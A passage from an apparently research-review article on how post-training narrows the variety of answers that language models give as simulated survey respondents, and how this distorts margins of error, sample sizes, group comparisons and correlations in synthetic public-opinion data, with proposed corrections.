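| Model | Exact answers predicted | Spread | Western countries | Other countries |
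|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained model with extra training on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Nearly all of the loss of variety came with supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages changed little. The variance of the base model's answers was about one and a half times that of people's answers, while the fine-tuned model's was about a third of people's. Accuracy barely changed, so the base model's extra variety evidently wasn't helping it tell people apart. Its average error, counting correct answers as zero, was also larger (1.12 points, against 0.93 for the fine-tuned model).

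Even so, the base model's overall distribution of answers was closer to the human distribution than any other model's, including the one with survey training. Spreading answers too widely caused a smaller mismatch than bunching them together.

The gap between Western and other countries also appeared during supervised fine-tuning. The base model had exaggerated the variety of opinion equally everywhere. Ziaei suspects the gap arises because non-Western populations appear less in the training text, but a shortage of text should already have affected the base model. If the shortage matters, it must worsen the later narrowing of opinion. The gap isn't universal, since Qwen 3.5 9B showed hardly any.

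#### Training on real survey answers

The last row of the table shows the effect of further preference training on 100,000 pairs of answers to 15 other survey questions. In each pair, the preferred answer was the person's own and the rejected answer was someone else's. Accuracy rose by 8 percentage points and the spread fell to 0.50, a quarter of the human variance. For Nigeria, the spread was 0.11, or about 1% of the human variance.

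Always giving each question's most common answer overall would have been right 52.6% of the time, and always giving the most common answer in each respondent's country would have been right 63.2% of the time. The extra training therefore moved the model toward giving everyone in a country the same answer to a question. It also brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one than it had been just before, because the answers now clustered closer to those people gave. A researcher who looked only at accuracy, or only at distance from the human distribution, would call this an improvement.

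Ziaei also tested whether rewarding a model for matching people's answers leads to unanimity. In one experiment, Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B with reinforcement learning. The reward for each answer was its share among people in the same country, divided by the share of the most common answer. A model maximizes this reward by always giving the most common answer, not by reproducing the human distribution, and the spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21. A reward for matching one person's exact answer changed almost nothing, perhaps because two people with the same persona often disagree, which made the rewards inconsistent.

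Supervised fine-tuning on the same survey answers raised Qwen's accuracy about as much as preference training did, to 53%, but reduced the spread less, from 0.73 to 0.68 rather than to 0.62. Centaur, a Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments, also learned from human answers. According to Hu and colleagues, it predicted people better than its base model did and kept the base model's strength on questions that divided people. Training on what people said or chose doesn't have to remove their disagreements if the data contain those disagreements and the training aims to reproduce them.

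### No single stage is to blame

In Tulu 3 the spread disappeared at supervised fine-tuning, whereas in OLMo-2 preference training did as much damage as fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' scores for three sizes of OLMo-2 make the picture messier:

| SimBench score | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
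| OLMo-2 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Preference training made the smallest model worse, as Jang and colleagues also found for that model, but it made the two larger ones better. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) provides evidence that preference training can harm larger models too. When the same models wrote stories, preference training cut variety by 21% at 7B and 26% at 13B, while supervised fine-tuning cut it by 42% and 15%, respectively.

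The 13B model became better at estimating human answers at the same stage at which its stories became more alike. Both results can hold because a SimBench score measures the accuracy of a stated distribution and does not measure how much separate replies vary. Much of the dispute over preference training is between studies that measured different things.

The training data matter as well. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 7B that shared a base model but had different post-training. They collected 16 replies to each prompt, on tasks ranging from arithmetic to contested topics, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning.

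| Change in variety, as % of the base model's | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (general assistant) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | | 93% |

The fine-tuning data for the Think model came from just two other models, and Think lost most of the variety in its answers at that stage. The data for Instruct came from more sources, and more of its loss came during preference training. The two models ended with nearly the same amount of variety. A training stage can only remove variety that is still there, so preference training will seem to have little effect on any model whose answers fine-tuning has already narrowed. That would explain why it reduced variety so little in Tulu 3.

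Of the training stages, reinforcement learning seems to contribute least to the loss of variety. When it was applied directly to the base model, with rewards for things like correct mathematics and code, 93% of the variety remained. Mistral-7B-v0.3, which apparently had no RLHF, also lost more variety than Llama, which did have it, although this evidence depends on the public description of Mistral's training being complete.

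Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's answers even though it uses the same loss as a base model's training. That loss penalises a model for leaving out minority answers, but only those that appear in the training data. If the fine-tuning data contain one good response to each prompt, written in one careful style by a couple of other models, a model minimises the loss by answering that way every time. This may explain why fine-tuning on survey answers from thousands of disagreeing people did little damage to Qwen, since the disagreement was in the data.

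### Value training or learning to follow instructions

Models also tend to repeat the same answer when no value is at stake, so harmlessness training alone may not explain why simulated respondents all give the approved answer. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 all 200 times.

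The researchers had classed 36 of their 100 Pew questions as factual and 64 as concerning values. The average error of the simulated answers was 0.46 on both kinds, although it should be higher on the values questions if training in values were the main cause. Varying the prompts lowered the error to 0.32 on factual questions but only to 0.38 on values questions. Perhaps something more than a tendency to give one answer makes the answers to values questions harder to change, though the two sets of questions may differ in other ways.

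The Think version of Olmo 3 provides similar evidence. It was fine-tuned on worked reasoning, not lessons in values, yet it lost 78% of its variety on prompts about contested topics, more than on most other tasks. However, the models that wrote the reasoning were themselves assistants and could have passed on their values. Think's replies to prompts about contested topics also still contradicted one another on balance, even though they had become similar in overall meaning. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected real disagreement or incoherence.

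Ku and colleagues found in Taiwan that removing safety training reduced accuracy by 6.1 percentage points for gpt-oss 120B and 2.3 for Gemma 3, with practically no loss for Qwen 3.5.

The case that value training causes convergence rests on answers to particular questions. After training on real survey responses, Ziaei's Tulu model still answered that wife-beating is never justifiable for all 1,544 respondents, including those in Kenya, where people's average answer was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. None of the 15 training questions concerned violence, so the model had little chance to learn otherwise. GPT-4o's answers to this question didn't vary either. But Qwen 3.5 9B's answers varied more than people's did and matched the individual respondent's only 18.5% of the time. Ziaei calls Qwen "unaligned", but it is also an assistant. Whatever values its developers trained into it did not make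 it give a single answer to this question, which is one of the least controversial moral questions in the survey.

SimBench provides a similar hint. Even the best models' predictions were often less accurate than an even split across the answer options on questions about manipulating others and about conspiracy theories, where many people give answers that an assistant would avoid. The models did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes. Hu and colleagues report these results only for tuned models, so they don't show whether the base models did better.

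Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, come closest to a before-and-after test of the direction in which post-training changes models. They compared 120 pairs of base models and assistants on how well the probabilities they gave to each move predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, and still did so by about five to one when both models got the same prompt. In one-shot games, the assistants predicted better by about four to one, and their predictions were closer to game theory's equilibrium.

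Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment makes models predict how people ought to behave, but "ought" can refer to either the textbook answer or the socially approved one. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to betray the other player, which is the textbook answer but not the approved one. The result therefore fits a model that has learned to give textbook answers better than one that has learned to give approved ones. It also concerns predictions about games and may not apply to opinions.

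Learning to follow instructions is therefore the better explanation for the loss of variety. A typical training example pairs a request with one good reply, and a model trained on many such examples will give its one good reply whether the request is for a number, a fact or a view on abortion. Value training more plausibly affects which reply counts as good on a sensitive question. No study has separated the effects of the two, because the released assistants have all had some of both. A clean test would train one copy of a base model to follow instructions on neutral subjects only and another with examples about values as well, then measure both the spread of answers and the desirability gap that Chapala and colleagues used. None of these before-and-after comparisons measured that gap, so the evidence that post-training reduces variety is much stronger than the evidence that it pushes opinions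 toward the approved answer.

### Which explanations survive

Skewed training text does not fully explain the convergence. In every model family that Jang and colleagues and Grief-Albert and colleagues compared, base models gave more varied answers than the assistants trained from them. Assistants could also often describe a range of opinion that their separate answers did not show. The training text may still determine which answer is most common when post-training begins.

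Shrinkage does occur, since the random forest in Taiwan also lost variety, but it doesn't explain the difference between countries. Ziaei calculated the spread that the best possible average-based predictions would have, given what the personas contain, and found almost the same value for Germany (0.30) and Nigeria (0.31). The survey-trained model had a spread of 0.71 for Germany and 0.11 for Nigeria, so it exaggerated the differences between Germans and suppressed even the predictable differences between Nigerians.

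The experiment with Qwen showed that rewarding a model for matching people's answers can produce near-unanimity. Mistral and the fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2 and Tulu 3 had lost variety without a stage that rewards whole answers in that way, so such a reward isn't necessary for the loss. Preference training can't fully explain it either. It can remove a great deal of variety when some is left, but fine-tuning has often already removed it.

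If an assistant model plays every respondent as the same character, base models should be better at answering as individuals, and assistants should be better at estimating populations. Grief-Albert and colleagues found roughly this pattern. However, a narrowing of the output predicts the first result equally well, and better instruction-following predicts the second, so the data don't so far require the assumption of a single character.

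All of these tests use models much less capable than frontier models, whose developers do not release the base versions, as Grief-Albert and colleagues point out. Jang and colleagues' pairs have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest models in the other survey studies have about 70 billion. The assistants differ widely on the five stated splits, with an average distance of 0.52 for GPT-4o, 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.29 for GPT-5.4. Without the base models, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.4 lost less variety in post-training or had more to begin with.

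## What the convergence does to simulated public-opinion data

Published polls usually include an average with a margin of error, a breakdown by group, and sometimes a claim about which opinions go together. Convergence among simulated respondents can make the margin of error and the breakdown badly wrong even when the average looks reasonable, so checking only the average misses most of the errors.

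### Margins of error

Suppose again that 60% of people support a policy and that 1,000 simulated respondents split 98/2. The usual 95% interval for a share $p$ among $n$ independent answers is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which here gives 97.1% to 98.9%. A poll of 1,000 people that found 60% support would have an interval of 57% to 63%. The simulation therefore looks more than three times as precise as the poll, although it is wrong by 38 points.

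The formula covers only the luck of the draw. The expected squared error of the estimate has two parts,

$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where $b$ is the bias, the difference between the share that the simulation settles on and the true share. In the example, $b^2$ is 0.144 and the second part is 0.00002. Using 10,000 simulated respondents narrows the interval to 97.7% to 98.3%, but the bias stays the same. Verasight found this in practice with its digital-twin system, THESEUS. Going from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

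Counting repeated answers from one persona as separate people makes the interval narrower still. Lam and colleagues' Singapore survey pooled 60,360 questionnaires, 30 from each of 2,012 personas. When all 30 answers from each persona to a question agree, the pooled questionnaires contain no more information on that question than 2,012 would. A margin of error calculated from the larger number would be too small by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5.

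### Too little spread, and studies that are too small

James Bisbee and four co-authors published an early test of these problems in 2024, which Bang and colleagues cite as evidence that simulated samples vary too little. They gave GPT-3.5 personas that each matched the demographic and political traits of one of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES). Each persona rated 16 groups, such as Muslims and the Republican Party, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Running each persona 30 times produced 3.6 million ratings.

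The simulated averages put the groups in roughly the right order, and each was within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a lenient standard because a standard deviation here is about 20 points. The simulated ratings also varied much less than people's, especially ratings of racial and religious groups. A pull toward approved answers might explain this, because many people know which feelings about other races and religions they are supposed to have, but the study didn't test this.

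Researchers who use such data to plan a survey will interview too few people. Bisbee and colleagues worked through an example about affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly partisans rate their own side than the other. The gap averaged 47.4 points in 2012, and the question was how many people a researcher would need to interview to detect a later rise. For a 99% chance of detecting a rise of $\delta$ when the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the answer is roughly

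$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 2.33)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise since 2012 (δ) | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 31.4 | 16.1 |
| Respondents needed | about 300 | about 30 |

Bisbee and colleagues calculated from the simulated data that a study would need 33 respondents to detect the rise. With the human values of $\delta$ and $\sigma$, a study of that size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. The narrow spread of the simulated answers accounts for a factor of 3.8 in the tenfold difference in required sample size, and the exaggerated rise accounts for the remaining factor of 2.6.

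### Averages, and whether the model has seen the answer

Silicon samples are most accurate for averages on questions that pollsters ask often. In the first of its four studies, Verasight gave GPT-4o-mini the traits of 1,500 real respondents, and the simulated approval rating for Donald Trump was off by only about four points. But the model wrongly predicted that about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him, so errors about individuals had largely cancelled out. On a new question about local zoning rules, the model put the wrong side ahead. It also exaggerated support for both options, because almost no simulated respondent answered "don't know". In a later study of 52 questions, on topics from health care to technology, the average error per answer option was 14.5 points.

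A model's training data contains thousands of reports of Trump's approval rating, so the model may repeat the published figure without simulating anybody. Testing on elections that haven't happened yet avoids this problem. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a test on 14 such races. The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state and had a GPT-6 model estimate how likely each persona was to vote for either candidate. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

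| 14 Senate races | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 | 10 |

The squared error splits into the average lean and the scatter around it. Without the lean, the typical error would be 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, so about two thirds of the difference in squared error came from the simulation's stronger lean toward Republicans. A left-leaning default would have shifted the results toward Democrats. The Republican lean more likely arose because the researchers had fitted the personas to the 2024 election results, which could have made the simulation reproduce the 2024 electorate in a better year for Democrats.

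Verasight sells human surveys, so it has an interest in this result too, but it documented its method publicly, and the model did not do far worse than the polls. The comparison was with a polling average, which combines several surveys and is harder to beat than a single poll. Fourteen races in one election are also a small sample, particularly since a national swing affects all of them at once. The test mostly shows that a current model can make a passable election forecast without matching the polls. It is weaker evidence about policy questions, where party loyalty is less of a guide to people's answers.

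### Groups that are too far apart or too close

Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too extreme. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, by 10 to 20 points on the feeling thermometer. Anyone relying on these data would overestimate how hostile Americans are to each other. Smith also faulted Pew's digital twins for exaggerating group differences.

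Verasight found the reverse in the Senate races. The simulation mostly matched the direction of group differences in a CNN voter poll, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small. The simulation's errors were largest for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. THESEUS had also pulled each party toward an even split.

Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Bisbee and colleagues copied each persona's party and ideology from the same real person. For THESEUS, Verasight started from census records, which contain no political information, and used separate statistical models to predict each person's party, ideology and past vote. If those predictions don't fit together, the sample will include "Democrats" whose other traits suggest a Republican, which will pull the average for Democrats toward the middle. Verasight also asked the model for probabilities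 instead of a single answer, which leaves some weight on the minority view. If this explanation is right, the way researchers build personas partly determines how polarised the simulated respondents appear.

The researchers can also set the share of undecided people themselves. In the THESEUS prompt, they told the model that "don't know" should get 2–5% on presidential approval and 18–35% on obscure policies. These ranges may be realistic, and they address the shortage of undecided respondents in the first study. But a simulation that is given this share can't be evidence of how many people are undecided.

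### Relations between attitudes

Political scientists often want to know which traits go with an opinion, such as whether religious people feel colder toward immigrants than others of the same age and party. Bisbee and colleagues estimated such relations with regressions on the human and simulated data. The coefficients differed significantly in 48% of cases, and 32% of those had the opposite sign, so about 15% of all the simulated coefficients had the wrong sign. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate. The simulation overstated the importance of party, and the coefficients for the other traits were far less accurate.

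Small errors about individuals can cause large errors about relations, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain with an example about donations and political affiliation. Suppose a simulation overstates Democrats' donations by $5 and understates Republicans' by $5. If the parties are equally large, the overall average is exactly right, but the difference between the parties is off by $10. In general, if $Z$ is the trait and $\varepsilon$ is the simulation's error for each person, the estimated effect of the trait is off by

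$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

High accuracy does not prevent biased estimates if the remaining errors depend on the trait. Hullman and colleagues cite a labelling task in which model answers were 90% accurate, yet the estimated coefficient was biased by about 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Party labels add to the distortion in simulated public-opinion data. Bang and colleagues found that party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones. An analyst using the simulated answers would conclude that little besides party influences opinion.

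Kumagae and Kaneko turned their comparison of complete questionnaires into a single score. They divided real respondents' distance to the nearest simulated respondent by their distance to the nearest other real one:

$$\text{coverage gap} = \frac{d_{95}(\text{real} \to \text{simulated})}{d_{95}(\text{real} \to \text{other real})}$$

Here $d_{95}$ is the distance within which 95% of real respondents have their nearest neighbour. A second human sample scores about 1, and higher values mean the simulation leaves some kinds of people out.

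| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of how pairs of answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws from the human totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Six language models with corrected totals | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

The models did worse than independent draws, which combine answers at random, but the draws came from the human totals for each group, which the models were not given. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' answers to match the same totals, the models did slightly better than the draws. Their answers evidently contain some information about which opinions go together, but less than a simple statistical model learns from human data.

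Llama 3.3 70B and two Google models simulated respondents close to typical people but missed unusual ones, which is convergence at the level of whole respondents. GPT-5.4-nano and two other models failed differently on the ANES, producing combinations of answers unlike anyone's in the human sample. Generating more respondents narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, Qwen 3.5 9B's gap was still 1.13, while independent draws had reached 1.00.

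### Who is using simulated respondents

Several large survey companies already sell simulated respondents or are considering it. YouGov (2026) promotes its digital twins as better than its competitors' because they draw on continuously updated information about real people. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* reports that Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics market synthetic panels or personas. Verasight reported in June 2026 that Gallup had begun to research whether the technology could work for its business.

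Simulated respondents also have a market in politics. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) discusses simulated focus groups for election campaigns with Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, who studied when parties can use them. Academic forecasters Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) asked in *Polling Without People* whether silicon samples could mimic human respondents in polls before the 2026 midterms.

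NORC, the research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs the General Social Survey, is more sceptical. Its *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* argues that trustworthy research still needs high-quality data from people. But NORC hasn't dismissed the technology. Huang, one of its statisticians, reports in *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans* that fine-tuning made a model's answers more like people's and more varied in attitude.

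### Prediction or measurement

Even if simulations became more accurate, there would still be reasons to survey people. Verasight calls simulated samples predictions of public opinion, not measurements of it. A poll can surprise the pollster because respondents know things the pollster doesn't. A simulation can only infer what people probably think from the model's training text and what the researcher supplies. Bisbee and colleagues add that surveys exist partly to check political power and track changes in opinion, and that relying on old text risks carrying past opinions into estimates of present ones.

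Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic. They identify five faults: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, sycophancy, inhuman ways of reaching an answer, and poor performance in new situations. They consider all five tractable and note that most studies have used only a few of the available methods for improving accuracy. In one study they cite, personas built from long interviews predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In another, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects of 70 experiments, after adjustment for measurement error, compared with 84% for members of the public.

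The 70 experiments tested how well models predict averages, a task on which post-trained models do relatively well. They don't show that simulated respondents disagree as people do. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that Park, Schoenegger and Zhu may have found their "correct answer" effect because they ran the model at a temperature of 1. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because if 99% of runs give the same one of two answers at a temperature of 1, about 91% would still give it at a temperature of 2.

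Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than following up a false one. This is reasonable, but it depends on simulations separating promising ideas from bad ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

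If 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, a model with both of those rates would confirm about 8 of the true ones and 75 of the false ones. About 10% of the confirmed hypotheses would be true, the same share as before the simulation. Most simulations should do better, because these are the highest rates reported and some non-significant human effects may be real. But the narrow spread of simulated answers makes false positives more likely, since even tiny differences become statistically significant. Ranking hypotheses by the size of the simulated effect would be safer than counting the significant ones.

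Sensitive subjects need extra care because the replication rate in the same review fell from 77% to 42% for studies on topics such as race and gender. A pull toward approved answers would do the most harm on these topics, but the rates alone can't show that it caused the drop.

For firm conclusions, Hullman and colleagues argue that it isn't enough to show that a simulation matched people on similar questions. They set two conditions for using simulated answers in place of human ones:

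- The model must not have seen the questions, or others from the same population of questions, in training. Otherwise its success on the test questions may not carry over to new ones.
- Replacing human answers with simulated ones must leave unchanged the averages from which the researcher calculates the result. For the donation example, this means that the errors must not differ by party.

The first condition is hard to check because few developers publish their training data. The second is harder to check because a researcher who could confirm it would already know the human result and would not need the simulation.

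### Correcting the simulation with human answers

Hullman and colleagues prefer a method that accepts that the simulation is biased. Researchers survey $n$ people, simulate the same people and also simulate a larger number $N$ of others. They then estimate the average as

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_n - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_n - \bar{f}_N\right)$$

where $\bar{Y}_n$ is the average human answer, $\bar{f}_n$ is the average simulated answer for the same people, and $\bar{f}_N$ is the average for the others. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the simulation predicts people. Because the simulation's bias is in both $\bar{f}_n$ and $\bar{f}_N$, it cancels out on average. In the 98/2 example, both would be about 0.98, and the estimate would stay near the human 60%.

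The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between simulated and human answers. When $N$ is very large, the survey becomes as precise as one with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

people. Convergence limits this gain, since answers that hardly vary can't track people's disagreements. With a simulated split of 98/2 and a human split of 60/40, $\rho$ can't exceed 0.17, even if every simulated opponent matches a real one. A survey of 500 people would then be worth at most 516.

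Real gains have been modest too. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. A gain of 13% could be worth having in a large survey on an important subject, but it is far from replacing human respondents, which the marketing of synthetic panels suggests is possible.

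Researchers can also adjust the simulated totals directly. This fixes the averages, but Kumagae and Kaneko's corrected models still left out some kinds of people. The adjustment also requires a human poll on the same question, which buyers of silicon samples probably want to avoid.

### Real disagreement or added noise

Asking for a whole distribution of answers, using a base model, and wording questions in the third person each help by some measures. Other remedies are meant to make the individual personas more varied, but some only add noise.

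Noise can make a simulation look more realistic. Suppose simulated opinions on climate policy and veterans' care correlate at 0.4, compared with 0.2 among people. If random noise then makes up half the variance in each answer, the simulated correlation falls to 0.2, the same as among people. But the personas' underlying views are as closely linked as before, and the same persona will often give a different answer when asked again.

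Bang and colleagues tried three common remedies: a higher temperature, instructions to avoid stereotypes, and invented life stories. With Qwen 3.8 27B, these brought the correlations between issues closer to the human ones, but the personas' answers were only 33% to 59% as stable as people's. In an earlier survey that asked people the same questions twice, ten days apart, 8.1% of answers switched sides, compared with 14.9% to 18.1% for the simulated respondents. A simulated panel would therefore have shown a large change in public opinion when nothing had happened. Kumagae and Kaneko similarly found that raising the temperature barely improved their models' coverage of real people but moved the simulated respondents further from the real ones.

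More information can even increase convergence. When Verasight put current news into the prompts, the simulated respondents' answers moved toward the national estimates in the briefing, as if the estimates were instructions. Combining answers from GPT and Claude models left the error about the same, which suggests that the two make many of the same mistakes.

Bang and colleagues' own remedy, latent-predisposition personas, gives each simulated respondent lasting reasons to disagree with their party:

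1. A random draw determines how closely the person follows politics, how important six basic values are to them, and where they depart from their party. People who follow politics less depart from it more often.
2. The model answers as that person, and the researchers sharpen its probabilities so that it usually gives the same answer again.
3. The researchers adjust the totals to match human results, overall or within each party.

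Simulated respondents now switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human rate. Bang and colleagues also measured the distance between the correlations among simulated opinions and those among human opinions. Two human samples were 1.10 apart. At 90% of human stability, the new personas were 1.65 from the human sample and the best alternative was 2.15 from it, so the method removed a little under half of the distance in excess of 1.10. When the researchers replaced the predispositions with irrelevant details such as hobbies, the distance was 2.10, so longer prompts alone don't explain the improvement.

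The disagreement is stable but partly invented, because a random number generator determines whether a particular simulated Democrat is unusually conservative on taxes. The simulated public can have about the right amount of disagreement, which is useful for testing a questionnaire or a statistical method, but it can't show which Democrats are conservative on taxes, or why.

The improvement was also less reliable with a frontier model. With GPT-6.1-Sol, after adjustment to human results within each party, a simple instruction to be diverse produced a lower error (1.91) than the new personas did (2.22). The new personas also still reacted too strongly to news stories. Real people's opinions moved by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Qwen personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for the new ones. Bang and colleagues say that a simulated public is no substitute for surveying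 real people.

### Choosing the analysis afterwards

A researcher can easily rerun a silicon sample with another model, temperature or prompt, and then report only the version that gives the expected result. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins tested how much these choices matter. Among 85 people who had answered questions about racial preferences and about whether the world is just, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.26. Across 252 ways of simulating these people, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

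With GPT-3.5, changing only the temperature changed the conclusion. The correlation was 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. Some of this variation is noise, because correlations among 85 respondents are imprecise. When Cummins split the human sample in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about the same as the typical error of the simulations (0.26). The average simulation was therefore about as good as a very small human sample, but the possible results varied enough to support almost any claim.

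The choices also affect how well the method appears to work. Argyle and colleagues tested whether simulated respondents reproduced the links between people's characteristics and their opinions, and Cummins repeated that test in 66 ways. Among the versions that produced enough usable answers, the match between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, while the original simulation scored 0.72. A researcher could therefore have found a defensible version to support either a critical or a favourable view of the method.

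Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance what the simulation must get right, report the results of every plausible version, and choose a version on one part of the human data before testing it on another. The last step matters most when the human sample is small. In the study of 85 people, the version that did best on one half of the data missed the correlation by 0.003 on that half and by 0.381 on the other. In the larger study, the best version's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

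Reports should also count the simulations that converged completely. Some of Cummins's simulations gave the same answer for the whole sample. Cummins had to leave these out of the analysis because a correlation can't be calculated without variation, but says that readers should treat them as failures. If researchers drop such cases without mentioning them, the published results will understate the convergence.

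These rules don't help when the model itself changes. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to the April ones, but by July, after OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5, the coldest ratings were noticeably warmer and the warmest slightly cooler. They suggest that further training on human feedback may have stopped the model from expressing strong dislike, or that new training text may have changed its answers. OpenAI had promised access to the old version only until September 2023, and nobody can repeat the survey after a company withdraws the model.
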